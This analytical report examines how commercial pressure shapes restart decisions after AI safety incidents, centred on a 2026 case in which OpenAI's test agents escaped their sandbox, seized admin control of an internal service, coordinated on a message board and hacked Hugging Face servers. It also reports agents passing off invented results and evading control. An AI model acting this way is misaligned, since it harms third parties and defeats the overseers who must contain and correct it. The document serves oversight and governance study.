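# Pressure to restore operations after a safety incident at an AI lab: where it comes from and what it does to safety decisions

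## What a lab stops and restarts after an incident

An AI lab sometimes has to stop part of its work because one of its systems has caused harm or done something nobody authorised. Someone must then decide when the work may restart. The people who make that decision, or people close to them, are often also responsible for revenue, release dates and the company's competitive position. Pressure to restore operations is the influence of these other duties on the decision. A release date that everyone at the lab knows can have the same effect as an order to restart.

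OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to decide what to stop and restart twice in July 2026. It halted some tests after trouble on an internal service and resumed them within days. About two weeks later, it learned that its AI agents had since broken into another company's servers.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks by themselves with software tools, inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Starting on 8 July, agents reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories, according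 to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, had a smaller part.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack, Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The damage to Hugging Face's customers seems to have been small: the company found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test they were trying to pass, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's own customers lost neither data nor service.

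Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and stopped it. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know whose agents or which model was behind the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to odd activity inside its research systems, and their inquiry led them to the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July.

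### Outages, incidents and the words for stopping

An outage is a loss of service in which the system has done nothing unauthorised. A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or exceeds its authorisation, in testing or in use. The two can look alike at first. Late on 4 July, before any of the events at Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI service that supplied agents with software packages stopped working. While restoring it on 5 July, staff found that something had taken administrator-level control of the service. Agents in a test had done it, and the volume of their activity had also brought the service down.

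Restoring service ends an outage, but it is weak evidence that a safety incident is over, because the system that misbehaved may do so again as soon as it has the opportunity.

Similar incidents are not rare. The Decoder reported that METR has collected 44 cases in which large AI companies' agents worked against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or passed off invented results as real. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had disclosed 27 of those cases. No court has tested the claim, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure is not a count of successful attacks.

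"Stopping" can mean several different actions. Containment means ending the unauthorised activity and keeping it from spreading. In the first hours of 20 July, for instance, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. A pause is a deliberate stop to a specific activity, for a set or open-ended period, such as OpenAI's later halt to one kind of training on its newest models. A rollback replaces a released model with an earlier version, so that customers still have a service while the lab withdraws the suspect model. A rollback would not have helped with the research model behind most of the July attack, because no customer had ever used it. Restart is the decision to resume training, testing, internal use or sale after any of these actions.

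How a lab classifies an incident also affects what it thinks it must do before restarting. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the event "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. Fixing the software vulnerability is a reasonable ground for restarting if the vulnerability was the problem, but if the problem is that the model looks for vulnerabilities, an unknown number may remain.

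### Who loses what

A lab can stop a training run, a test programme, the internal use of a model, a public product or a planned release. Who loses out, and how soon, depends on what the lab stops.

Pausing a training run does not interrupt the products customers already pay for, such as ChatGPT. The researchers lose time, and the company loses some of its lead or falls further behind. Customers may notice only months later, when a new model arrives late. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a plainer account published the same day as the technical report, that its safety work after the incident, with the largest planned training run on hold, had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

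Stopping a test programme deprives safety staff of information they want and delays any release that depends on the results. OpenAI runs cyber tests, including those it restarted on 7 July, to find out what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. The wish to restart tests may therefore come from the people most worried about the model, as well as from those who want to sell it.

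When a lab stops using a model internally, its staff lose a tool. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case, which OpenAI had described a day earlier. The company paused a pre-release model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. How much such a stop disrupts work depends on how many people relied on the model. Only a small number of OpenAI employees used the research model behind the July attack, and the company shut it down entirely by the end of that month.

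Withdrawing a public product is the most abrupt of the five. Customers, some of whom have built their own services on it, lose it at once, and the lab starts losing revenue and goodwill the same day. Delaying a release takes away nothing that outsiders already had, but it costs the company sales it was counting on and leaves executives to explain the missed date to investors. Outsiders see immediately that a product has been withdrawn, but they learn that a training run or test has stopped or restarted only if the lab tells them.

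### From detection to restart

A full response to a safety incident has seven stages: detecting the problem, containing it, preserving the evidence, finding the cause, fixing it, testing the fix and only then restarting the work. OpenAI began this process twice that summer, on 27 June and 19 July, and had not finished the second response by 26 August. The table below compares the two responses, using the technical report and the plainer account that OpenAI published that day.

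| Stage | First response, 27 June to 7 July | Second response, from 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An alert on 27 June; the outage of 4 July prompted a closer look | An alert on 19 July; the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |
| Contain | OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and had shut down nearly all work with the research model's family by 23 July |
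| Preserve evidence | Staff kept the compromised service's storage | Staff kept files that agents had left on an outside service |
| Find the cause | Staff identified weaknesses in the service | OpenAI reviewed records of millions of model runs, with outside groups examining part of the events |
| Fix | Staff blocked the known weak points and rebuilt the service | OpenAI removed the service from the test environment, cut network access and extended monitoring |
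| Test the fix | OpenAI describes no test before the restart | OpenAI was using smaller training runs and tests to check its safeguards; the largest run was still on hold on 26 August |
| Restart | Cyber tests resumed on 7 July | Work resumed case by case; some remained stopped on 26 August |

A lab can go wrong in deciding whether to stop a run and how quickly. Responders traced the 27 June alert to agents in a cyber test that were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required, which was in effect a decision to resume it, and agents kept their access to the service for another week. Even on 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first moves to stop the tests, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. California alleges that on 20 September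 OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes but the training run continued for another two hours.

A lab in a hurry is more likely to skip preserving evidence, finding the cause and testing the fix than to skip containment and repair. Nobody can work on a service that is down or that agents have visibly taken over, but a rebuilt service runs just as well without the other three steps.

The quickest way to restore a compromised machine is to wipe it and build a new one, but this can destroy evidence. OpenAI's rebuild in early July cleared the agents' message board as a side effect, though staff had kept the old storage. Two weeks later, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response, and the two companies realised that they might be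 investigating the same incident. The connection would have been harder to make if someone had deleted the files to clean up.

The first response fell short in its search for the cause. According to OpenAI's log, staff opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and sent traffic to a rebuilt service at 01:16 the next morning. The timeline in the company's plainer account lists the rebuild under 8 July. Tests resumed on 7 July, when, according to OpenAI, nobody had yet understood the wider implications of the message board and the internet access. An internal team had seen signs of both in late May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July incident.

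OpenAI looked for causes over the following weeks and found them mostly outside the package service. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to go out of bounds. Training had sometimes rewarded them for doing so. None of this had changed by 7 July. The agents went back to the same tasks and within about a day had reached the public internet again by another route. METR has proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. The proposal addresses this kind of cause, which a list of closed software holes would miss.

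Testing the fix might have exposed the problem even without a diagnosis. OpenAI's log records three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. All three failed, so the new restrictions blocked something. But three failed attempts are weak evidence that the service would withstand the large numbers of persistent agents that would soon be probing it, and the technical report describes no deliberate attempt to break the service before the tests resumed.

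It would be unfair to assume that the people on duty that weekend knew all this. They had found that a system was compromised, closed the routes they knew of and reported the flaw to the software's maker, which is a reasonable response to an ordinary break-in. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its published accounts do not show that anyone pressed the responders to hurry.

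### The people and the question

Engineers run the systems, trace the fault and carry out the stop and the restart. Safety staff judge how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards suffice. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from across the company makes recommendations to the leadership. Executives act on such advice and are also responsible for budgets and release dates. Directors oversee the executives, and at OpenAI the board's Safety and Security Committee received regular briefings on the July restrictions and their impact. Investors supply the money and take no part in the response, though executives and directors need their continued support.

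It is not publicly known which of these people approved the restart of 7 July. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were not entirely clear.

Nearly everyone at a lab wants stopped work to resume, including people who would refuse to allow it that day. This wish is a problonly when it changes their judgement of whether resuming is safe. One way to check is to imagine the same people judging the same evidence when nothing depended on the restart date. If they would have asked for another week or one more test, the wish affected their judgement. It did no harm if they would still have said yes, even if the decision turned out badly.

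Two explanations for the 7 July restart fit the record. The responders may have resumed the tests because they did not know what the team in May had seen. In that case communication failed, and a calmer schedule would not have helped. Or the wish to restart the tests may have made a quick repair seem sufficient, so nobody looked for what the team in May knew. Outside scrutiny has not settled which explanation is right. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, a period that begins on the day the tests resumed.

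## What a board can order, and what it gets to know

OpenAI has not said whether any director knew of the 7 July restart before it happened. By law, a board usually has the final say on such decisions, since directors appoint the chief executive and can overrule management. After a safety incident, that authority amounts to three powers that work quite differently.

Directors can stop work or order executives to stop it, which takes little evidence because a serious worry is reason enough. They can also insist that nothing restarts without their permission. This is harder to do well, because they must judge whether a repair is good enough, and most of the evidence comes from the people who want to restart. Finally, they can dismiss the chief executive, which requires no technical evidence but may disrupt the company far more than the incident did.

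### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, divides decisions about releasing a model among three levels. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee, approves or rejects the recommendation and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

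The advisers depend heavily on the people they advise. Leadership appoints them for one-year terms, chooses their chair and can decide without them. OpenAI added a line to make clear that the group cannot "filibuster".

Directors come last in this sequence, and the chief executive's approval of a release stands unless they step in. In practice, this puts the burden of proof on a director who has doubts, and that director must also hear of the decision in time. OpenAI has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly, in which the group's chair works out an immediate response with leadership, but it has no step for telling the board.

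OpenAI also wrote the framework mainly with releases in mind. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, where it could create a new kind of severe threat, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is a sort of restart criterion, a condition for resuming work that the lab set in advance. The framework offers much less for an incident during testing. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are not working, it commits to checking the evidence and reviewing the safeguards, but no specific person or group has to approve the restart. The cyber tests that resumed on 7 July may never have gone through this process.

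In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe. The company described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach.

### The power to halt a release

When OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024, its job was to advise the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and four of the company's technical and policy experts, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* (2024). Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when the board gave it wider authority.

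Its present powers come largely from an agreement with two state governments. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have objected. They agreed not to, on conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and, in very similar terms, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

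The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and is entitled to the information its directors regularly receive and any additional safety information they receive.

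Neither agreement mentions restarting a test or a training run. The California agreement promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and a restart after a break-in would seem to be one. But the contract that creates this right is not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a restart needs the committee's consent.

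Some critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence came out the following May, when Kolter testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused its leaders of betraying the charity. (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk planned to appeal.) Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and he recalled no pushback.

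This is the best evidence so far that directors can slow a release at an AI lab, although it comes from the committee's own chair, and the public does not know when or why the committee acted. It also suggests that directors can often stop a release just by asking a question, because the launch waits for the answer. They can do this when a model reaches the committee before launch, but they cannot question a test programme that resumes two days after staff discover a compromised system unless someone tells them about it.

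The nonprofit's board can also appoint and remove the company's directors, which on paper is an even stronger power. But Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, noted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that the two boards had identical members apart from Kolter. The nonprofit's directors would therefore mostly be using this power on themselves.

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not yet done so. The two directors OpenAI had added in July sat on both boards, and both ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. Also in September, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. Alignment is the study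 of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

His arrival gives the committee technical expertise, but he cannot inspect a lab alone. The coalition found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, and its members serve part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a grant-making organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may not be his full view of the nonprofit, but it is an odd description of an organisation whose committee can halt the corporation's releases.

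Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They choose some of its directors, and Anthropic designed the trust so that they would eventually choose a majority. The trustees therefore influence safety decisions mainly by choosing directors, whereas OpenAI's committee can intervene over a particular model. Choosing directors is too slow to help in the week after an incident. But the trustees are separate from the directors they choose, which avoids the overlap that weakens OpenAI's nonprofit.

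### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors have dismissed a chief executive once, and they reversed the decision within days under pressure from executives, investors and staff. No safety incident had led to the dismissal, and there was no stopped work to resume, so the episode differs from a case where a board presses engineers to restore operations. People nonetheless often cite it as proof that a board cannot resist commercial pressure.

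On Friday 17 November 2023, Altman joined a video call from Las Vegas. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, told him that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out. Altman asked how he could help. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the business magazine 中国企业家杂志, retells this scene from Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, which draws on more than 300 interviews. In its public statement, the board gave one reason, that Altman had not been consistently candid with the directors, and offered no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

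Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, immediately began working on a plan to bring Altman back, according to reports summarised in *One of the two female OpenAI board members* (Robison, 2023). Nadella had leverage because Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, partly as computing power. Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house. His phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day, according to a New Yorker article quoted in *OpenAI #16*, a blog post by thezvi.

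Talks had failed by Sunday night. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, and Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. They said Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Murati signed first, although she had earlier told the board about problems with Altman's management, and Sutskever signed as well. Many of the signatories also had money at stake. OpenAI had been preparing a sale in which employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put it in doubt.

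Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the directors, later described more personal pressure. She said a lawyer for OpenAI told her that the dismissal might bring the company down, and that she would breach her legal duties as a director if she did not resign at once. Toner answered that even the company's destruction might be consistent with its mission.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, left the board. Adam D'Angelo, the fourth director who had voted to dismiss him, stayed with two new directors, Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers.

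### Commercial pressure or a badly handled dismissal?

It is easy to argue that the directors faced commercial pressure. Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's computing power and could offer every employee a job. The staff could all quit, and many of them stood to lose a large payment if Altman did not return. The directors had full legal authority to dismiss him, but they could not make anyone stay.

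Another explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They gave the staff one vague sentence. Their first choice of successor wanted Altman back, and their second came from outside the company and had no time to win anyone over. Toner has said employees thought the only options were Altman's return with a new board or the end of OpenAI. Since the board had not explained its decision, other people did. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, a movement whose followers tend to favour caution with advanced AI. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the decision was about trust rather than AI safety, and she later wrote that the directors had not wanted to slow the company's work.

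The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, criticized the old board for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning the main people affected or giving Altman a chance to respond, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The firm found that the board was entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. Toner and McCauley rejected that conclusion. The Decoder reported their complaint that OpenAI had neither explained how the firm reached it nor shared the report inside or outside the company. A summary from the side that won is weak evidence that the dismissal was unjustified. It is more believable about the board's haste, because much of that happened in public.

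Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter even though they already knew the reasons, which helps in choosing between the two explanations. Sutskever had put together seventy pages of internal messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not run the company, and Murati had made her own complaints. A fuller statement from the board would have told them little that was new, so poor communication does not explain why they changed their minds. They probably feared that the company would fall apart.

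The other employees had seen none of this evidence, and a better explanation might have kept some of them from signing. A successor who was ready to stay would probably have helped more, because the threat to leave would have been weaker if OpenAI had had a believable future without Altman. Microsoft and the staff would have had leverage whatever the directors did, but the directors' lack of preparation made it much easier to use.

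The crisis is a poor guide to what would happen if a board refused to allow a restart. If the directors had held back one model for a month, Altman would have kept his job and the staff would have had little reason to leave. The opposition would presumably have been weaker, though it might still have been considerable if investors were counting on the model.

### What the directors were not told

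The board's complaint when it dismissed Altman was that it could not rely on what he told it, and this matters more for restart decisions than the struggle that followed. In a 2024 interview, Toner said that the directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked.

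In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, Toner treated the ChatGPT episode as a sign of how fast AI companies make decisions under competition, and said again that the board had not received the information it needed to do its job. A board would remedy concealment and speed differently, but in both cases directors who want a say in a restart hear about it afterwards.

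Information often reached the directors through executives who went around Altman. Two of them told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust him, according to Toner's account in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (Zeff, 2024). Murati testified at the Musk trial that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Sutskever sent his seventy pages as self-deleting messages, reportedly because he feared Altman. If a chief scientist with a board seat took such precautions, an ordinary engineer would have had good reason to keep quiet.

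All of these people had fallen out with Altman, at least for a time, and the WilmerHale review found that he did not have to be removed. Even so, their accounts agree on the main point, and several gave theirs independently of Toner.

### Years of security warnings

A board can also receive a warning and still be unable to act on it. In November 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that OpenAI employees had been raising concerns about the company's security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had taken these concerns to top executives and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

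In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some directors later that year, after an outsider had broken in and taken details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only internal chat channels open to the whole company.

Most of these warnings were about theft by outsiders, which is a separate problem from an AI system exceeding its authorisation, but a sandbox that nobody has checked is a risk in both cases. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes, and that employees often modified those tools without anyone testing the changes for security problems.

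OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. She said its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. The company said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and keeps much of its most sensitive work under strict access controls. One of Reuters' sources said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure.

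The report supports the claim that staff warned the board. It does not establish that the board ignored them, because it does not describe what the directors did next. They may have pressed management and received assurances. A part-time director who hears alarm from a researcher and confidence from management has little basis for choosing between them unless someone independent examines the systems.

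### Judging a restart from the boardroom

If executives asked the Safety and Security Committee to approve a restart, its members would depend on management for most of what they knew. They can demand reports, but only about matters they have heard of. Kolter is entitled to see what the company's directors see, but that also comes largely from management. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed of the safety and security incidents that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that the committee is now overseeing its investigation of the attack.

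The leaders who dealt with the incident in July did not understand what another team had seen in May, so even a completely candid briefing on 6 July would have given the committee a mistaken picture. Toner complained that management withheld what it knew, and directors who rely on management cannot easily tell that apart from management not knowing.

Directors who cannot assess a technical claim can still ask how the staff arrived at it. They can ask who looked for the cause, and whether those people spoke to other teams that had seen similar behaviour. They can ask whether anyone has deliberately tried to break the repaired system. They can also ask whether anyone on the safety staff disagrees, and whether the committee can talk to that person without an executive in the room. Asking on 6 July whether anyone had tried to break the system might have been enough to delay the restart, since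 OpenAI describes no such attempt.

The last question depends on people being willing to answer it. Aschenbrenner took his memo to directors while he still worked at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote to the committee only after the company had dismissed them in autumn 2026, for reasons the two sides dispute. Directors can learn what they missed from a former employee's letter, but it is likely to arrive after the restart they might have wanted to prevent.

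## Why directors and executives want work to resume

Even with better information, there would still be some reasons for a hasty restart. The executives who brief the directors usually want stopped work to resume, and some directors share their reasons. There is good evidence that these incentives exist, but much weaker evidence that any of them caused a particular restart. There is no known published account of a board ordering engineers to restore operations.

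### Lost sales

The income lost when a lab withdraws a product matters most to the chief executive and to executives with revenue targets. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, or about $137 million a day, according to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Axios had reported a figure near $70 billion in late September, or about $190 million a day. But Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* cites a source who put the September figure at $50 billion, so the lower number looks safer.

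Annualised revenue is a projection, which OpenAI calculates by adding its income from active subscriptions to a yearly estimate based on recent usage. Its reported revenue for the third quarter was about $10 billion, or $109 million a day.

Even that figure is the cost of withdrawing everything OpenAI sells, whereas a training pause delays new models and leaves machines idle. If a new model would add a hypothetical $10 billion a year to revenue, launching it two weeks late would cost about $380 million, while OpenAI's total revenue over the same two weeks would be about $1.9 billion. The loss would be smaller if customers bought the model two weeks later, and larger if they signed with a rival in the meantime.

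Delay can still be expensive because customers move quickly to new models. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

OpenAI's executives were under pressure over revenue by the end of the year. November's revenue figure was nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. On 3 December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that most projects should aim to pay off within about six months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). The Journal's sources did not mention safety pauses. They blamed the shortfall largely on a poorly received model, GPT-6.2, but a disappointing model also gives executives a reason to want the next one sooner.

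### Idle computing capacity

Labs rent much of their computing power under long contracts and owe the rent whether or not they use the machines. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is roughly $100 million a day. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

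The pressure to resume work falls on finance chiefs and on research leaders who have been waiting for their share of computing capacity. Anthropic has told investors that its income depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Slow growth could therefore leave it short of cash and at greater risk of default (summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

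The lab owes the same rent on its machines whether or not it pauses, so a pause adds nothing to that bill. The lab loses the work the machines would have done, but it may be able to give them other work. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it needed the capacity for existing ones. A lab that short of machines could use some of those from a paused training run to serve paying customers. Not all hardware is interchangeable, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI made such a switch during its pauses, but the full rent clearly overstates what a pause wastes.

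### Customers and their contracts

Most of OpenAI's revenue now comes from businesses, up from around 30 per cent, Brockman said in an interview (Perez, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). He said the company had learned that it must show these customers it would be a reliable long-term partner. If a model becomes unavailable, their complaints will quickly reach the executives who sold it.

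The complaints may also reach the board directly, because two of OpenAI's directors run companies that are significant customers. There is no evidence that either has pressed for a restart.

Large customers' contracts are mostly private, so it is hard to judge what a lab would owe them after withdrawing a model for safety reasons. The nearest evidence comes from a different kind of problem, Anthropic's ongoing dispute with the Pentagon over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

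Customers who worry about a supplier's reliability might react the same way to a withdrawn model, but they might also react that way to a model that breaks into other companies' servers, so a fast restart does not always help to keep them. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its internal systems has good reason to prefer a supplier that spends an extra week on a repair.

### What staff own

Many employees are paid partly in shares, so anything that lowers the company's value lowers their pay. At OpenAI, much more money is at stake now than in the share sale that Altman's dismissal put in doubt. By August 2026 the company had completed a share buyback of nearly $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), which did not identify the sellers. Its latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, but it had cut the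 size of the round and the valuation it wanted.

Employees who hold shares can add to the pressure to restart without asking for it. An engineer who thinks a repair is inadequate may know that saying so will delay a launch colleagues are counting on. This is an inference from how staff are paid, and nobody has shown that it affected the 7 July restart.

Staff can also push for a pause. When OpenAI paused some of its model work in August 2026, it had already lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and other senior people with safety backgrounds. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said that more researchers would leave without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. A few hard-to-replace researchers might have some of the leverage over executives that most of the staff had over the directors in 2023.

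### A coming stock-market listing

A company planning an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, wants investors to see rising figures. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and Brockman has said it will be ready in 2027. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and raised $81 billion in November in the largest offering on record.

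Brockman told staff in his December memo that becoming a public company would bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's business figures. Several top executives had left within a month, and he had been rebuilding the leadership team, hoping to overtake Anthropic among business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Within weeks of the filing, OpenAI was missing its own revenue target. If OpenAI's executives or directors hold back a model under those conditions, outsiders will have better evidence of their independence than any governance document.

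New shareholders will have little formal power over such decisions at Anthropic. The company's founders control a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the directors. Public shareholders will have votes, but the founders can always outvote them on ordinary matters. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) therefore goes too far in complaining that public shareholders will have no voice at all.

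Executives who have nothing to fear from a shareholder vote may still worry that investors will sell, because a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep staff who are paid in shares. A bad enough incident would also lower the price. Anthropic warned that a serious safety incident at any leading lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Directors who take that warning seriously have a financial reason for caution, although the loss it describes is less certain than the loss from missing a quarter's financial targets.

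### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI described the change as part of "streamlining" before its IPO. If the report is right, the company reorganised its assessment of severe risks within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, while preparing to sell shares.

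"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget apologised for its original story and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that the FT's and OpenAI's accounts both have senior specialists responsible for separate kinds of risk. They disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists around those specialists. The FT had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI issued its denial.

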